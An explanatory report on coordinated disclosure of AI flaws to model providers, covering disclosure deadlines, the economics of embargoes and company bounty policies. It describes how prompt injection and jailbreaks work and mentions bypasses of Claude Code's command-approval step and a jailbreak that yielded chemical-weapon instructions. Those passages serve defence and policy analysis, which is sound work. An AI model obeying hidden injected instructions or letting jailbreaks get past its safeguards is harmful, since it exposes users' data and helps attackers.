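# Coordinated disclosure of AI vulnerabilities to model providers before publication

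## What coordinated disclosure is and how AI flaws differ from software bugs

Coordinated disclosure means telling a company privately about a flaw in its product and waiting to publish until the flaw is fixed or an agreed or announced date arrives. The practice comes from software security, where it has customary deadlines, an international standard and a shared numbering system for known vulnerabilities. AI researchers have adopted it. When they find a way to make a model leak data, ignore its safeguards or expose its users, many first notify the provider, the company that develops the model or offers it to users.

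Someone who finds a flaw (the reporter) can stay silent, publish immediately, or coordinate disclosure with the company. Silence leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Immediate publication, which security researchers call full disclosure, lets users protect themselves but gives attackers the same information at the same time. In coordinated disclosure, the reporter tells the company privately and waits to publish. During this embargo, the company works on a fix while the reporter withholds the details and any proof of concept (a working demonstration of how to exploit the flaw).

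Companies add their own terms. Some run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope. Some offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within the rules. Others ask for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the reporter from revealing the finding without consent, so the finding stays secret if consent is never given. When a flaw affects several companies, a third party called a coordinator can send the report to all of them and help set the publication date.

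### How software security arrived at deadlines

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a Cornell graduate student, crippled much of the network that preceded today's internet. Two scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led the response and then recommended a permanent team. According to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, that team existed by 14 November, at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA (1988) announced it a month later as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. It became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated vulnerability reports ever since.

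CERT/CC at first published nothing until the software vendor had a fix. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, blamed this rule for years of inaction, because vendors faced no publication of flaws they left unfixed. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. Frustrated researchers began posting their findings on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Vendors hurried to respond, but attackers also read the lists.

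In October 2000, CERT/CC told Bugtraq's readers that it would now publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology reported that CERT/CC still declined to publish exploits, the code that carries out an attack. A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, denounced full disclosure as "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other worms that had followed researchers' demonstrations.

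In his answer to Culp, Schneier described danger as a curve over time. The curve rises when someone finds a flaw and again as word spreads. It jumps when someone writes a tool that needs no skill to use, and falls after a patch, though never to zero. Schneier called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Culp hoped to shrink it by limiting who knows about the flaw. Schneier objected that the researcher is not always the first finder, that vendors dismiss vague warnings as theoretical, and that only demonstration code proves a patch works. Still, he opposed handing out easy-to-use attack tools and publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody can easily repair. He wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then keep to the publication date.

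That compromise took years to gain acceptance. A draft standard by Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal drew little enthusiasm in 2002, according to SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure*. In 2014 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 29147, which they revised in 2018. It covers how vendors should receive reports and issue advisories, and lets the parties decide the publication date.

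Google's researchers adopted disclosure deadlines after letting vendors choose the date for over a decade. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, found that many fixes had taken more than six months and some never came, so it set a 90-day limit. In January 2015 it published Microsoft flaws two days before the planned patch, and eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* recounts that a Microsoft security director objected in public. From February that year, Project Zero could grant 14 extra days to a vendor with a fix about to ship. By July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. Some of that success may have come from delaying fixes for flaws reported by others, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of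 those without a deadline.

### Current deadlines

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day disclosure deadline set in 2000. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days in its *Disclosure Policy*. It used to allow 180, and it credits the cut with faster fixes. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its rule with a flat 90-day deadline that will shrink in two steps to 30 days, as Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure*. Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which covers flaws that the AI company finds in other people's software.

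| Organisation | Time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Sooner for active attacks or especially serious threats; later if a standard or a core part of an operating system has to change |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Separate Google policy for flaws under attack; sooner if details are already public or the vendor asks; rare extensions |
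| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 15 business days if the vendor cannot be reached; 30, 60 or 90 days after a faulty patch; rare extensions |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | Seven days for flaws under attack; negotiable where a fix is hard to deploy |

Google also sets a seven-day deadline for flaws under attack, according to Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which a flat 90-day rule has since replaced. Under the earlier policy, a vendor that patched a bug within 90 days got another 30 for users to install the update, so a bug fixed on day 47 was published on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 was published on day 113. Both would now be published on day 90 unless the vendor asked for an earlier date, so the change lengthens the wait for some bugs that are fixed quickly and shortens it for those fixed late.

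Both new schedules are responses to the use of AI to find bugs. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and Anthropic reports that different parties increasingly find the same bug. An embargo protects users only while outsiders don't know about the flaw, so faster rediscovery weakens the case for a long embargo.

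Vendors warned Project Zero that abruptly shortening disclosure deadlines would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Engineers might also rush to fix a minor bug with a deadline before a worse one without, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero therefore chose the gradual schedule. CERT/CC is more sceptical of short deadlines. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation and sees little benefit in going lower. Anthropic and CERT/CC let a bug's severity affect the disclosure date, while Silvanovich rejects it as a criterion because severity has no bearing on how likely attackers are to find the bug.

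### A software report from start to finish

A reporter who wants CERT/CC's help submits a form. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, analysts try to verify the report and may decline even a valid one because the flaw is minor or they are short of staff. If they accept it, they contact the vendor and plan to publish a note 45 days after the first contact attempt, or on another negotiated date. For a long time, the parties exchanged messages on VINCE, which CERT/CC hosted. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, launched its own replacement on 17 September 2026, according to French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

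CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) describes one case that went through this process. The researcher Tomas Illuminati found that several programs treated two spellings of a file name as different files while Apple's file system treated them as the same file, which could let an attacker get around file protections. CERT/CC notified Apple on 20 May 2026, the Apache Commons project a week later, and others in June. Apache Commons rejected the report on 11 June, arguing that any fault would lie in other people's code that used its library, but offered to help build a safer feature. The maintainers of setuptools, a Python packaging tool, released a corrected version. CERT/CC published its note on 16 November, 180 days after the first notice, which was four times the standard period. The note credited Illuminati and included the Apache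 objection in full.

The note also lists CVE identifiers, among them CVE-2026-45110 for the archive library libarchive. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. Each identifier contains a year and a serial number, and lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. Many vendors are authorized to assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC assigns them when no affected vendor can or will. Entries then pass to the US National Vulnerability Database, where a full entry gives the product, the type of weakness and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and on the damage to confidentiality (whether secrets leak), integrity (whether someone can tamper with data) and availability (whether the system keeps running).

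### Kinds of flaw in AI products

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Much of what goes wrong with AI falls outside that definition. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the wider word "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the policy is written down. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) instead uses the word for unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. This gives the provider's own documentation more influence over what counts as a flaw.

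Conventional bugs are the simplest case because the disclosure rules for software apply to them unchanged. AI products run on ordinary code, and CVE entries exist for the widely used libraries NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch.

Prompt injection works because a language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them against its user's interest. An assistant that can read private files or send messages may then leak the files or act without permission. Some of these attacks cause the same kind of damage as conventional software exploits. For example, CVE-2023-29374, a flaw in the LangChain library for building AI applications, allowed attackers to run their own code on the host computer.

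In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who words a request so that the model produces what its safeguards should block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum for the think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few. A jailbreak can be dangerous without leaking data or damaging the provider's systems, because the danger lies in what the user does with the answer. CVSS doesn't measure that, so CNAS and others have proposed separate severity scales.

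Other attacks extract information that the provider meant to keep private. Attackers can get a model to reproduce text from its training data, which may include personal details or copyrighted work. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times cited word-for-word reproductions of its articles as evidence. Cattell and colleagues remark that smaller injured parties seldom have the money or press attention to pursue such a claim. Attackers can also extract the model itself, obtaining a working copy or some of its internal numbers. The first CVE for a problem in a machine-learning model, CVE-2019-20634, concerned the copying of an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint, and the remedy was to reveal less about the filter's scoring. Side channels leak information indirectly, such as through the timing or size of encrypted messages, from which an eavesdropper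 may guess what a conversation is about.

Some AI flaws involve no attacker. Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor certified as unbiased but that later proves biased against a group the auditor never examined. As with a security bug, the people affected need to know, and the provider deserves a chance to correct the flaw. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether the reporter's examples are representative, and a provider can dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check.

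### Four differences that matter for disclosure

A conventional exploit usually either works or fails, but an attack on a language model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, because the model normally chooses its words partly at random. Errors are also normal for such systems. In Cattell and colleagues' example, a vendor learns almost nothing from one junk email that gets past a spam filter, while a repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A provider that tries it only ten times has a 90% chance of seeing ten refusals and wrongly concluding that the report is false. To show with 95% confidence that a fix has pushed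 the rate below 1%, the provider needs to see the attack fail about 300 times in a row. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and the success rate. It also identifies the exact model version and how the reporter accessed it, details that most of the 12 reporting systems surveyed by Longpre and colleagues do not ask for in any standard way.

Fixes for AI flaws are also less final. A programmer can remove the cause of a software bug by correcting the faulty code, but a jailbreak has no faulty line to correct. The model has learned from examples roughly which requests to answer and which to refuse, and Hayum argues that any such approximation leaves gaps. Providers can train the model on the reported attack or add classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Either measure may stop the reported attack but miss a reworded version, and stricter screening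 also blocks harmless requests. Software vendors ship faulty patches too, which is why the Zero Day Initiative has special deadlines for them, but a complete repair is normally possible in software. A reporter who promises to publish a jailbreak "after the fix" may therefore have no clear moment to wait for.

Hayum's figures show that defences can withstand many attempts, but that a clean test guarantees little. By January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts against one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. In April the UK's AI Security Institute used a new method to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different companies' systems, so the comparison is loose. Still, calculations based on repeated attempts hold only if the attack stays the same, and attackers change their methods.

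An attack on one company's model often works on its competitors' models, probably because they learn from similar data by similar methods. Such a transferable flaw differs from a universal jailbreak, which covers many requests but may work on only one model. Software has shared flaws too, but in the file-name case CERT/CC told the other vendors. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI reports do not share them by default, so the reporter has to write to every provider separately, although CERT/CC also accepts reports about AI. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen leaks and slower patches when others shared theirs. Telling only some providers is also risky, because if the first to fix the flaw then publishes, it exposes the customers of all the rest.

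Most consumers use models on a provider's servers, where a change reaches everyone at once. This nearly eliminates what Silvanovich calls the "patch gap", the time between the release of a fix and its installation, and so removes one reason to withhold details after a repair. But central control also makes repairs harder to verify. Users rarely see which version they have, and Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a flaw once the provider has fixed it. CVE identifiers for hosted services are correspondingly rare.

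Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run. They can publish a safer version later but cannot recall the copies already made. Installed software has a similar problem, except that its owners usually want the patch. Someone who runs a downloaded model to misuse it would rather keep the version that a jailbreak works on. An embargo still gives the developer time to improve the next version and gives companies that host the model time to add their own filters.

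## When to publish an attack, according to formal models

Economists model a planner who chooses the embargo length that causes the least total harm. They built their models for software, where a fix normally ends the danger, so the results need adjusting for AI flaws that a provider can only partly repair.

### Why vendors patch too late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models disclosure as a game between a software vendor and a planner in the role of CERT/CC. The planner announces how long the vulnerability will stay secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Releasing a patch sooner costs the vendor more, but delay increases users' losses, because some attackers may find the vulnerability during the embargo and many more will learn of it on publication.

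The vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. The planner cannot order a patch, but it can set an earlier deadline for publication. Losses jump at publication, including the vendor's share, so an earlier deadline gives the vendor a reason to patch sooner. If the deadline is too early, attackers learn the details before users have a patch. The best deadline therefore tends to lie between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, and in some cases the vendor releases its patch exactly on the deadline.

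Arora, Telang and Xu found that a longer embargo does not always improve a patch's quality when the vendor chooses both its quality and its date, although vendors often say that more time produces better patches. They also found that the best deadline is shorter when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature, because publication helps these users immediately. Total losses can still rise, because the users who protect themselves leave the others worse off.

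Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, found that the best disclosure policy depends on the risk of attack before and after publication, the users' costs, and the vendor's incentive to write a patch. They also found that warning selected users before a patch exists does not necessarily reduce total losses.

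A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can learn from it, as Silvanovich warned. Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, modelled this problem as a game in which a hacker must expend effort to search for unknown vulnerabilities. If searching is hard, the hacker may never find the vulnerability unless an update reveals it, so disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy. AI is making it easier, which on Canann's reasoning strengthens the case for disclosure. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, draw a gloomier conclusion from the same result. They argue that once searching takes almost no effort, attackers find the vulnerability with or without disclosure, and careful timing no longer protects anyone.

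### Evidence from software

The case for deadlines assumes that publication makes vendors work faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested this by comparing how quickly vendors patched public and still-secret vulnerabilities, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of finishing each day, that increase would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

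People chose which vulnerabilities to publish, so their choices may explain part of the difference. The direction of the difference matches Project Zero's experience after it introduced deadlines. AI providers may not respond to publicity as software vendors did, especially when they have no complete fix to offer.

Publication also helps attackers. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on those disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack was more likely to come early, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population. Together with Arora and colleagues' result, this means publishing before a patch exists shortens the dangerous period but raises the risk on each day of it.

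A more radical position is that much of the work of finding and publishing vulnerabilities isn't worth the effort. Landolt and colleagues cite Eric Rescorla, who in 2005 found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities makes software much better. If the supply of vulnerabilities is practically endless, removing one leaves attackers many others, while publishing it exposes everyone who has not patched. The evidence on supply is mixed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, cites one study that found vulnerabilities declining in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits and another that found no clear decline in mature software. Rescorla's argument may apply more strongly to jailbreaks, because blocking one wording leaves many others.

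### A worked example

These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an attacker independently finds a flaw at a rate of 0.01 a day, or after 100 days on average. The flaw does 1 unit of harm a day once that attacker has it, and 10 units a day once it is public but unfixed. A fix ends all harm.

If the reporter publishes immediately and the provider hurries out a fix in 20 days, the harm is 20 × 10 = 200.

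If the reporter tells only the provider, the chance that the attacker has found the flaw by day *t* is 1 − exp(−0.01*t*). Since such an attacker does 1 unit of harm a day, that probability is also the expected harm on day *t*. Adding up the days until the fix on day *F* gives

*F* − (1 − exp(−0.01*F*))/0.01.

Suppose the provider takes 400 days when there is no deadline. The expected harm is then 400 − 98 = 302. If the provider instead meets a 90-day deadline on the last day, the expected harm is 90 − 59 = 31.

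| What the reporter does | Day of the fix | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | 20 | 200 |
| Reports privately, sets no deadline | 400 | 302 |
| Reports privately with a 90-day deadline, which the provider meets | 90 | 31 |
| Same deadline, but the provider misses it and fixes the flaw 20 days after publication | 110 | 231 |

Setting a deadline works best because the attack stays secret and the fix still comes reasonably quickly. A private report without a deadline is also better than immediate publication if the fix arrives within about 295 days, but a provider under no pressure may take longer than that.

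A missed deadline is worse than immediate publication, because users suffer both the embargo and the exposure. The reporter should still publish on day 90 if the alternative is to wait until day 400, since publishing adds 200 units of harm and waiting adds 271. But if the provider needs only ten more days, an extension adds about 6 units and publishing on time adds 100, which supports granting occasional short extensions. A provider that expects an extension every time will plan for day 100, and the reporter will face the same choice again.

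### If outsiders find flaws faster

The harm from secrecy depends largely on how often others independently discover the same vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unknown vulnerabilities each year, roughly a sixtieth of the rate in the example. At the lower rate, even the 400-day wait would do only about 13 units of harm, and a reporter would have little reason to press a slow provider.

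Experiments with AI suggest the old estimate may no longer hold. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten AI models on 95 software vulnerabilities that other AI systems had already discovered. The best single model found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found 84. Three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) found a lower success rate in a much smaller test. The best of its three models found three of six bugs linked to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, succeeding in 5 of 18 attempts. Both tests used code already known to contain a bug, whereas an attacker has to decide where to look, so neither result can be converted into a daily rate. The tests also didn't cover flaws in AI models themselves.

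Suppose AI raised the rediscovery rate in the example tenfold, to 0.1 a day. A 90-day embargo would then lead to about 80 units of harm instead of 31, and a 30-day embargo to about 20. Faster rediscovery is therefore a good reason to shorten a deadline, but it does not alone justify immediate publication. Even if an attacker had the flaw from the first day, 90 days of secrecy would lead to 90 units of harm, compared with 200 for publishing immediately. Immediate publication would do less harm only if the secret attacks did more than about 2.2 units of harm a day. This is why organisations set much shorter deadlines for flaws that attackers are already using on a serious scale.

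A shorter deadline works only if the provider can meet it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation with a limited capacity for repairs and a queue of discovered vulnerabilities. Once reports arrive faster than staff can sort and fix them, further discoveries lengthen the queue, and attackers get more time to exploit the unfixed vulnerabilities. In the worked example, a provider in that position would miss a 30-day deadline however strong its incentive.

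The speed of attack after publication is also uncertain. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses data from a tracking site, the Zero Day Clock, in which the median time from disclosure to first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, even though the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. The Zero Day Clock's median covers only exploited vulnerabilities. A vulnerability from 2025 that attackers first use in 2028 is not yet in the data, so attacks in recent years look faster than they will when the data is more complete. Exploits that appear on the day of disclosure also count as zero days. The Clock's trend is too large to dismiss, but it is weak evidence for any particular deadline.

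Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for a disclosure deadline to protect users: attackers don't already know the flaw, the company patches it before attackers find it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out the flaw. They argue that AI weakens all three. In their game, defender and attacker each move through a series of steps, with some probability of completing the current step each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Giving both sides a better AI model at the same time makes attacks more frequent and doesn't help the defender much, whereas giving it to the defender first reduces attacks. A panel of simulated experts, all running on the same AI model, supplied the probabilities, so the size of these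 effects is guesswork.

AI models that run on a provider's servers largely avoid the nine-week wait. In Landolt and colleagues' game, attackers stop reverse-engineering patches once installation takes about two weeks or less. So for a hosted AI model, the provider's ability to write an effective fix matters more than how quickly users adopt it.

### Whether publication helps attackers more in AI

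In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics used arguments from the same field. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such tools to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that an attacker could easily do the same.

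Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that the critics had borrowed conclusions from a field where publication is unusually helpful to defenders. They proposed judging any publication by how much attackers and defenders each gain from it. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply a published method but could not have invented it. Defenders gain if they did not already know of the danger, if publication brings more people to work on it, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread.

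Most of these factors favor publishing software vulnerabilities. Within weeks, programmers can often write a patch that removes the vulnerability, and automatic updates distribute the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with research on making dangerous viruses, some of which have no vaccine, and with nuclear engineering, where knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

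Shevlane and Dafoe place many misuses of AI nearer to these examples, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening telephone calls would require surveillance and produce false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh that harm.

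In response to the usual argument for publishing, that capable attackers will work out the method themselves, Shevlane and Dafoe say that some state agencies might, but that most wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. Large technology companies may also be the most likely to discover a defence independently, in which case they would learn little from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the other common argument, that a rival team will soon publish the same result, because every team could use it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

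In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to releasing AI models for anyone to download. They agreed that this favours attackers more than releasing ordinary open-source software does, but stressed that too many factors affect the balance for anyone to predict it reliably.

A more important limit is that Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about the misuse of AI research in general, not about flaws that a reporter finds in a particular company's AI model. The company can usually respond to such a flaw by changing the model centrally, which counts in favour of disclosure under their framework. A data leak from a hosted assistant is therefore much like a software vulnerability. A jailbreak is harder to classify. The provider can respond quickly, as in software, but the response may be incomplete, and the harm falls on people outside the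 system, as with the synthetic voice. Their argument against publication is therefore strongest for working jailbreaks and weakest for leaks that the provider has repaired.

### Flaws that cannot be fixed

In 2003 a researcher showed how anyone with one ordinary key to a building could derive the master key that opens every door. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which building managers find useful. AI products can also have weaknesses that can't be fully removed without giving up a useful feature. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of AI companies' disclosure policies by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), takes its title from the view that some abuse is inseparable from a product's purpose.

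The result of the worked example changes if no fix ever arrives. Suppose the affected AI model stays in use for a year. Publishing everything on the first day causes 365 × 10 = 3,650 units of harm. A 90-day embargo causes 31 units while it lasts and 10 a day for the remaining 275 days, or 2,781 in total. The embargo only postpones the harm from publication, and the total is lower only because the model retires on a fixed date. Permanent silence causes 268 units, so if publication does nothing except inform attackers, the reporter should never publish.

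That answer depends on the assumptions that the reporter publishes everything an attacker needs and that users can do nothing to protect themselves. Suppose instead that the reporter describes the danger without the working method, so that harm rises to 2 units a day instead of 10, and that users take precautions that prevent 60% of it. The harm after publication is then 0.8 units a day, which is less than an attacker who found the flaw independently would do in secret.

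| What the reporter publishes | When | Expected harm over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full details, no precautions possible | Day 0 | 3,650 |
| Full details, no precautions possible | Day 90 | 2,781 |
| Nothing | Never | 268 |
| Warning only, with precautions | Day 0 | 292 |
| Warning only, with precautions | Day 90 | 251 |
| Warning only, with precautions | Day 161 | 244 |

The warning should come once secrecy is as harmful as publication. In this example, that happens on day 161, when the chance that the attacker already has the flaw reaches 80%. If rediscovery were ten times as fast, it would happen on day 16. If publication would cause more than 1 unit of harm a day, secrecy never becomes as harmful. Publishing full details meets the same standard only if precautions prevent more than 90% of the harm that would otherwise follow.

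The decision therefore depends more on how much the reporter reveals than on the date. Shevlane and Dafoe list the options in rising order of practical use: basic findings, detailed results, code, data, trained models, and easy-to-use tools. Leaving out the tools mainly hinders less skilled attackers, although other people's follow-up work often supplies them. It also hinders defenders who want to test their own systems and outsiders who want to check the reporter's claims.

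A warning is most useful to people who can act on it. A company whose AI assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection can stop the assistant from reading outside email or sending messages on its own. Users worried about a data leak can stop entering confidential material. The potential victims of a jailbreak can take fewer precautions, because they may never have used the product. Shevlane and Dafoe object similarly to calls to "warn society" about machine-written text, arguing that people learn of a problem they cannot solve and may begin to distrust true information as well.

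Most of the benefit of publishing a jailbreak has to come in other ways. Customers can choose a safer product, other providers can test for the same weakness, and researchers can work on defences for the next model. The example leaves out these benefits because they arrive later and are hard to count, which biases it against publication. Many of these benefits do not require a working attack, so they support publishing a jailbreak's existence and general nature more than its exact wording.

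A partial fix affects the calculation the same way users' precautions do. If new filters stop half of the attacks that full publication would cause, harm falls from 10 units a day to 5, and silence still causes less harm. If they stop 95%, harm falls to 0.5 units a day, and publishing full details becomes better than silence once the attacker is more likely than not to have the flaw, on about day 69. A reporter can't judge this from the provider's announcement of a fix alone, because it depends on how many reworded versions of the attack still get through.

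## What providers' and evaluators' disclosure policies say

Under the disclosure models above, the reporter decides when to publish and how much to reveal, but a reporter who wants a reward or legal protection has to accept the provider's rules on both. Those rules depend more on the kind of flaw than on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI ask anyone who finds a conventional vulnerability to keep it secret while they fix it, and then expect to agree a publication date. They pay for only a few kinds of jailbreak and require an NDA when they do. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

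### Which flaws are in scope

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) allows researchers to report technical vulnerabilities in the company's websites, applications and other online systems, such as a flaw that lets an attacker read a database. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with what the models write. Anthropic took reports through an unpaid programme on HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes for companies, until May, when it closed the programme and sent researchers to a paid bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

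Anthropic's paid bounty also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Anthropic asks researchers to email it about safety problems instead. Even a flaw within scope may earn nothing if Anthropic already knows about it. Claude Code, its programming tool, asks users for approval before it runs a command. In May, Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways to bypass this step, and warned that it would probably close new reports of bypasses as duplicates.

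OpenAI runs several bounties, of which the one for conventional vulnerabilities pays the most. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. High-quality reports earn more, and OpenAI values a reliable proof of concept because it helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it.

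OpenAI's July 2024 bounty rules offered rewards of up to $20,000 but excluded model safety issues. OpenAI wrote that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that they often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty for risks that do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections that make an AI agent (a product that acts on the user's behalf) leak data or take a harmful action. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways to evade account bans. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. This bounty also excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

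A prompt injection qualifies for the safety bounty only if it works at least half the time. The threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes less reliable attacks that are still dangerous because an attacker can repeat them with little effort.

Google began rewarding reports about its AI products in 2023 and later gave them a dedicated programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (failures of a model to behave as its developers intended) as out of scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher maximum reward and reports Google's reasoning, which is that a reward programme is not the right way to deal with content problems and that users should report them through the products themselves.

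Google has also argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, dispute this, pointing out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks once given a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a provider may block one class quickly and still lack a lasting remedy for the rest. But the lack of a lasting remedy doesn't explain the limits Barton-Cooper and Gleave found when they tried Google's reporting tools. They could flag a single answer as unsafe but could not explain the technique behind it or track what Google did with the report.

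Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the same exclusion at Meta and SpaceXAI. These companies' programmes focus on problems such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts, so a prompt injection that caused one of those harms might qualify. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

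Some providers also discount harmful answers that add nothing to what is already available. In its original criteria, Google (2023) excluded uses of AI that other tools already made possible, and harmful answers that anyone could find online. OpenAI's safety bounty similarly excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. These exclusions spare staff from reading many trivial reports, but they also require reporters to judge how useful an answer would be to a criminal, which may take expertise in weapons or hacking as well as AI.

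The scope of these programmes depends heavily on whether engineers can make a specific repair. Most programmes exclude jailbreaks that produce weapons advice, even though these are far more dangerous than the minor website bugs they can pay for.

### Bounties for dangerous jailbreaks

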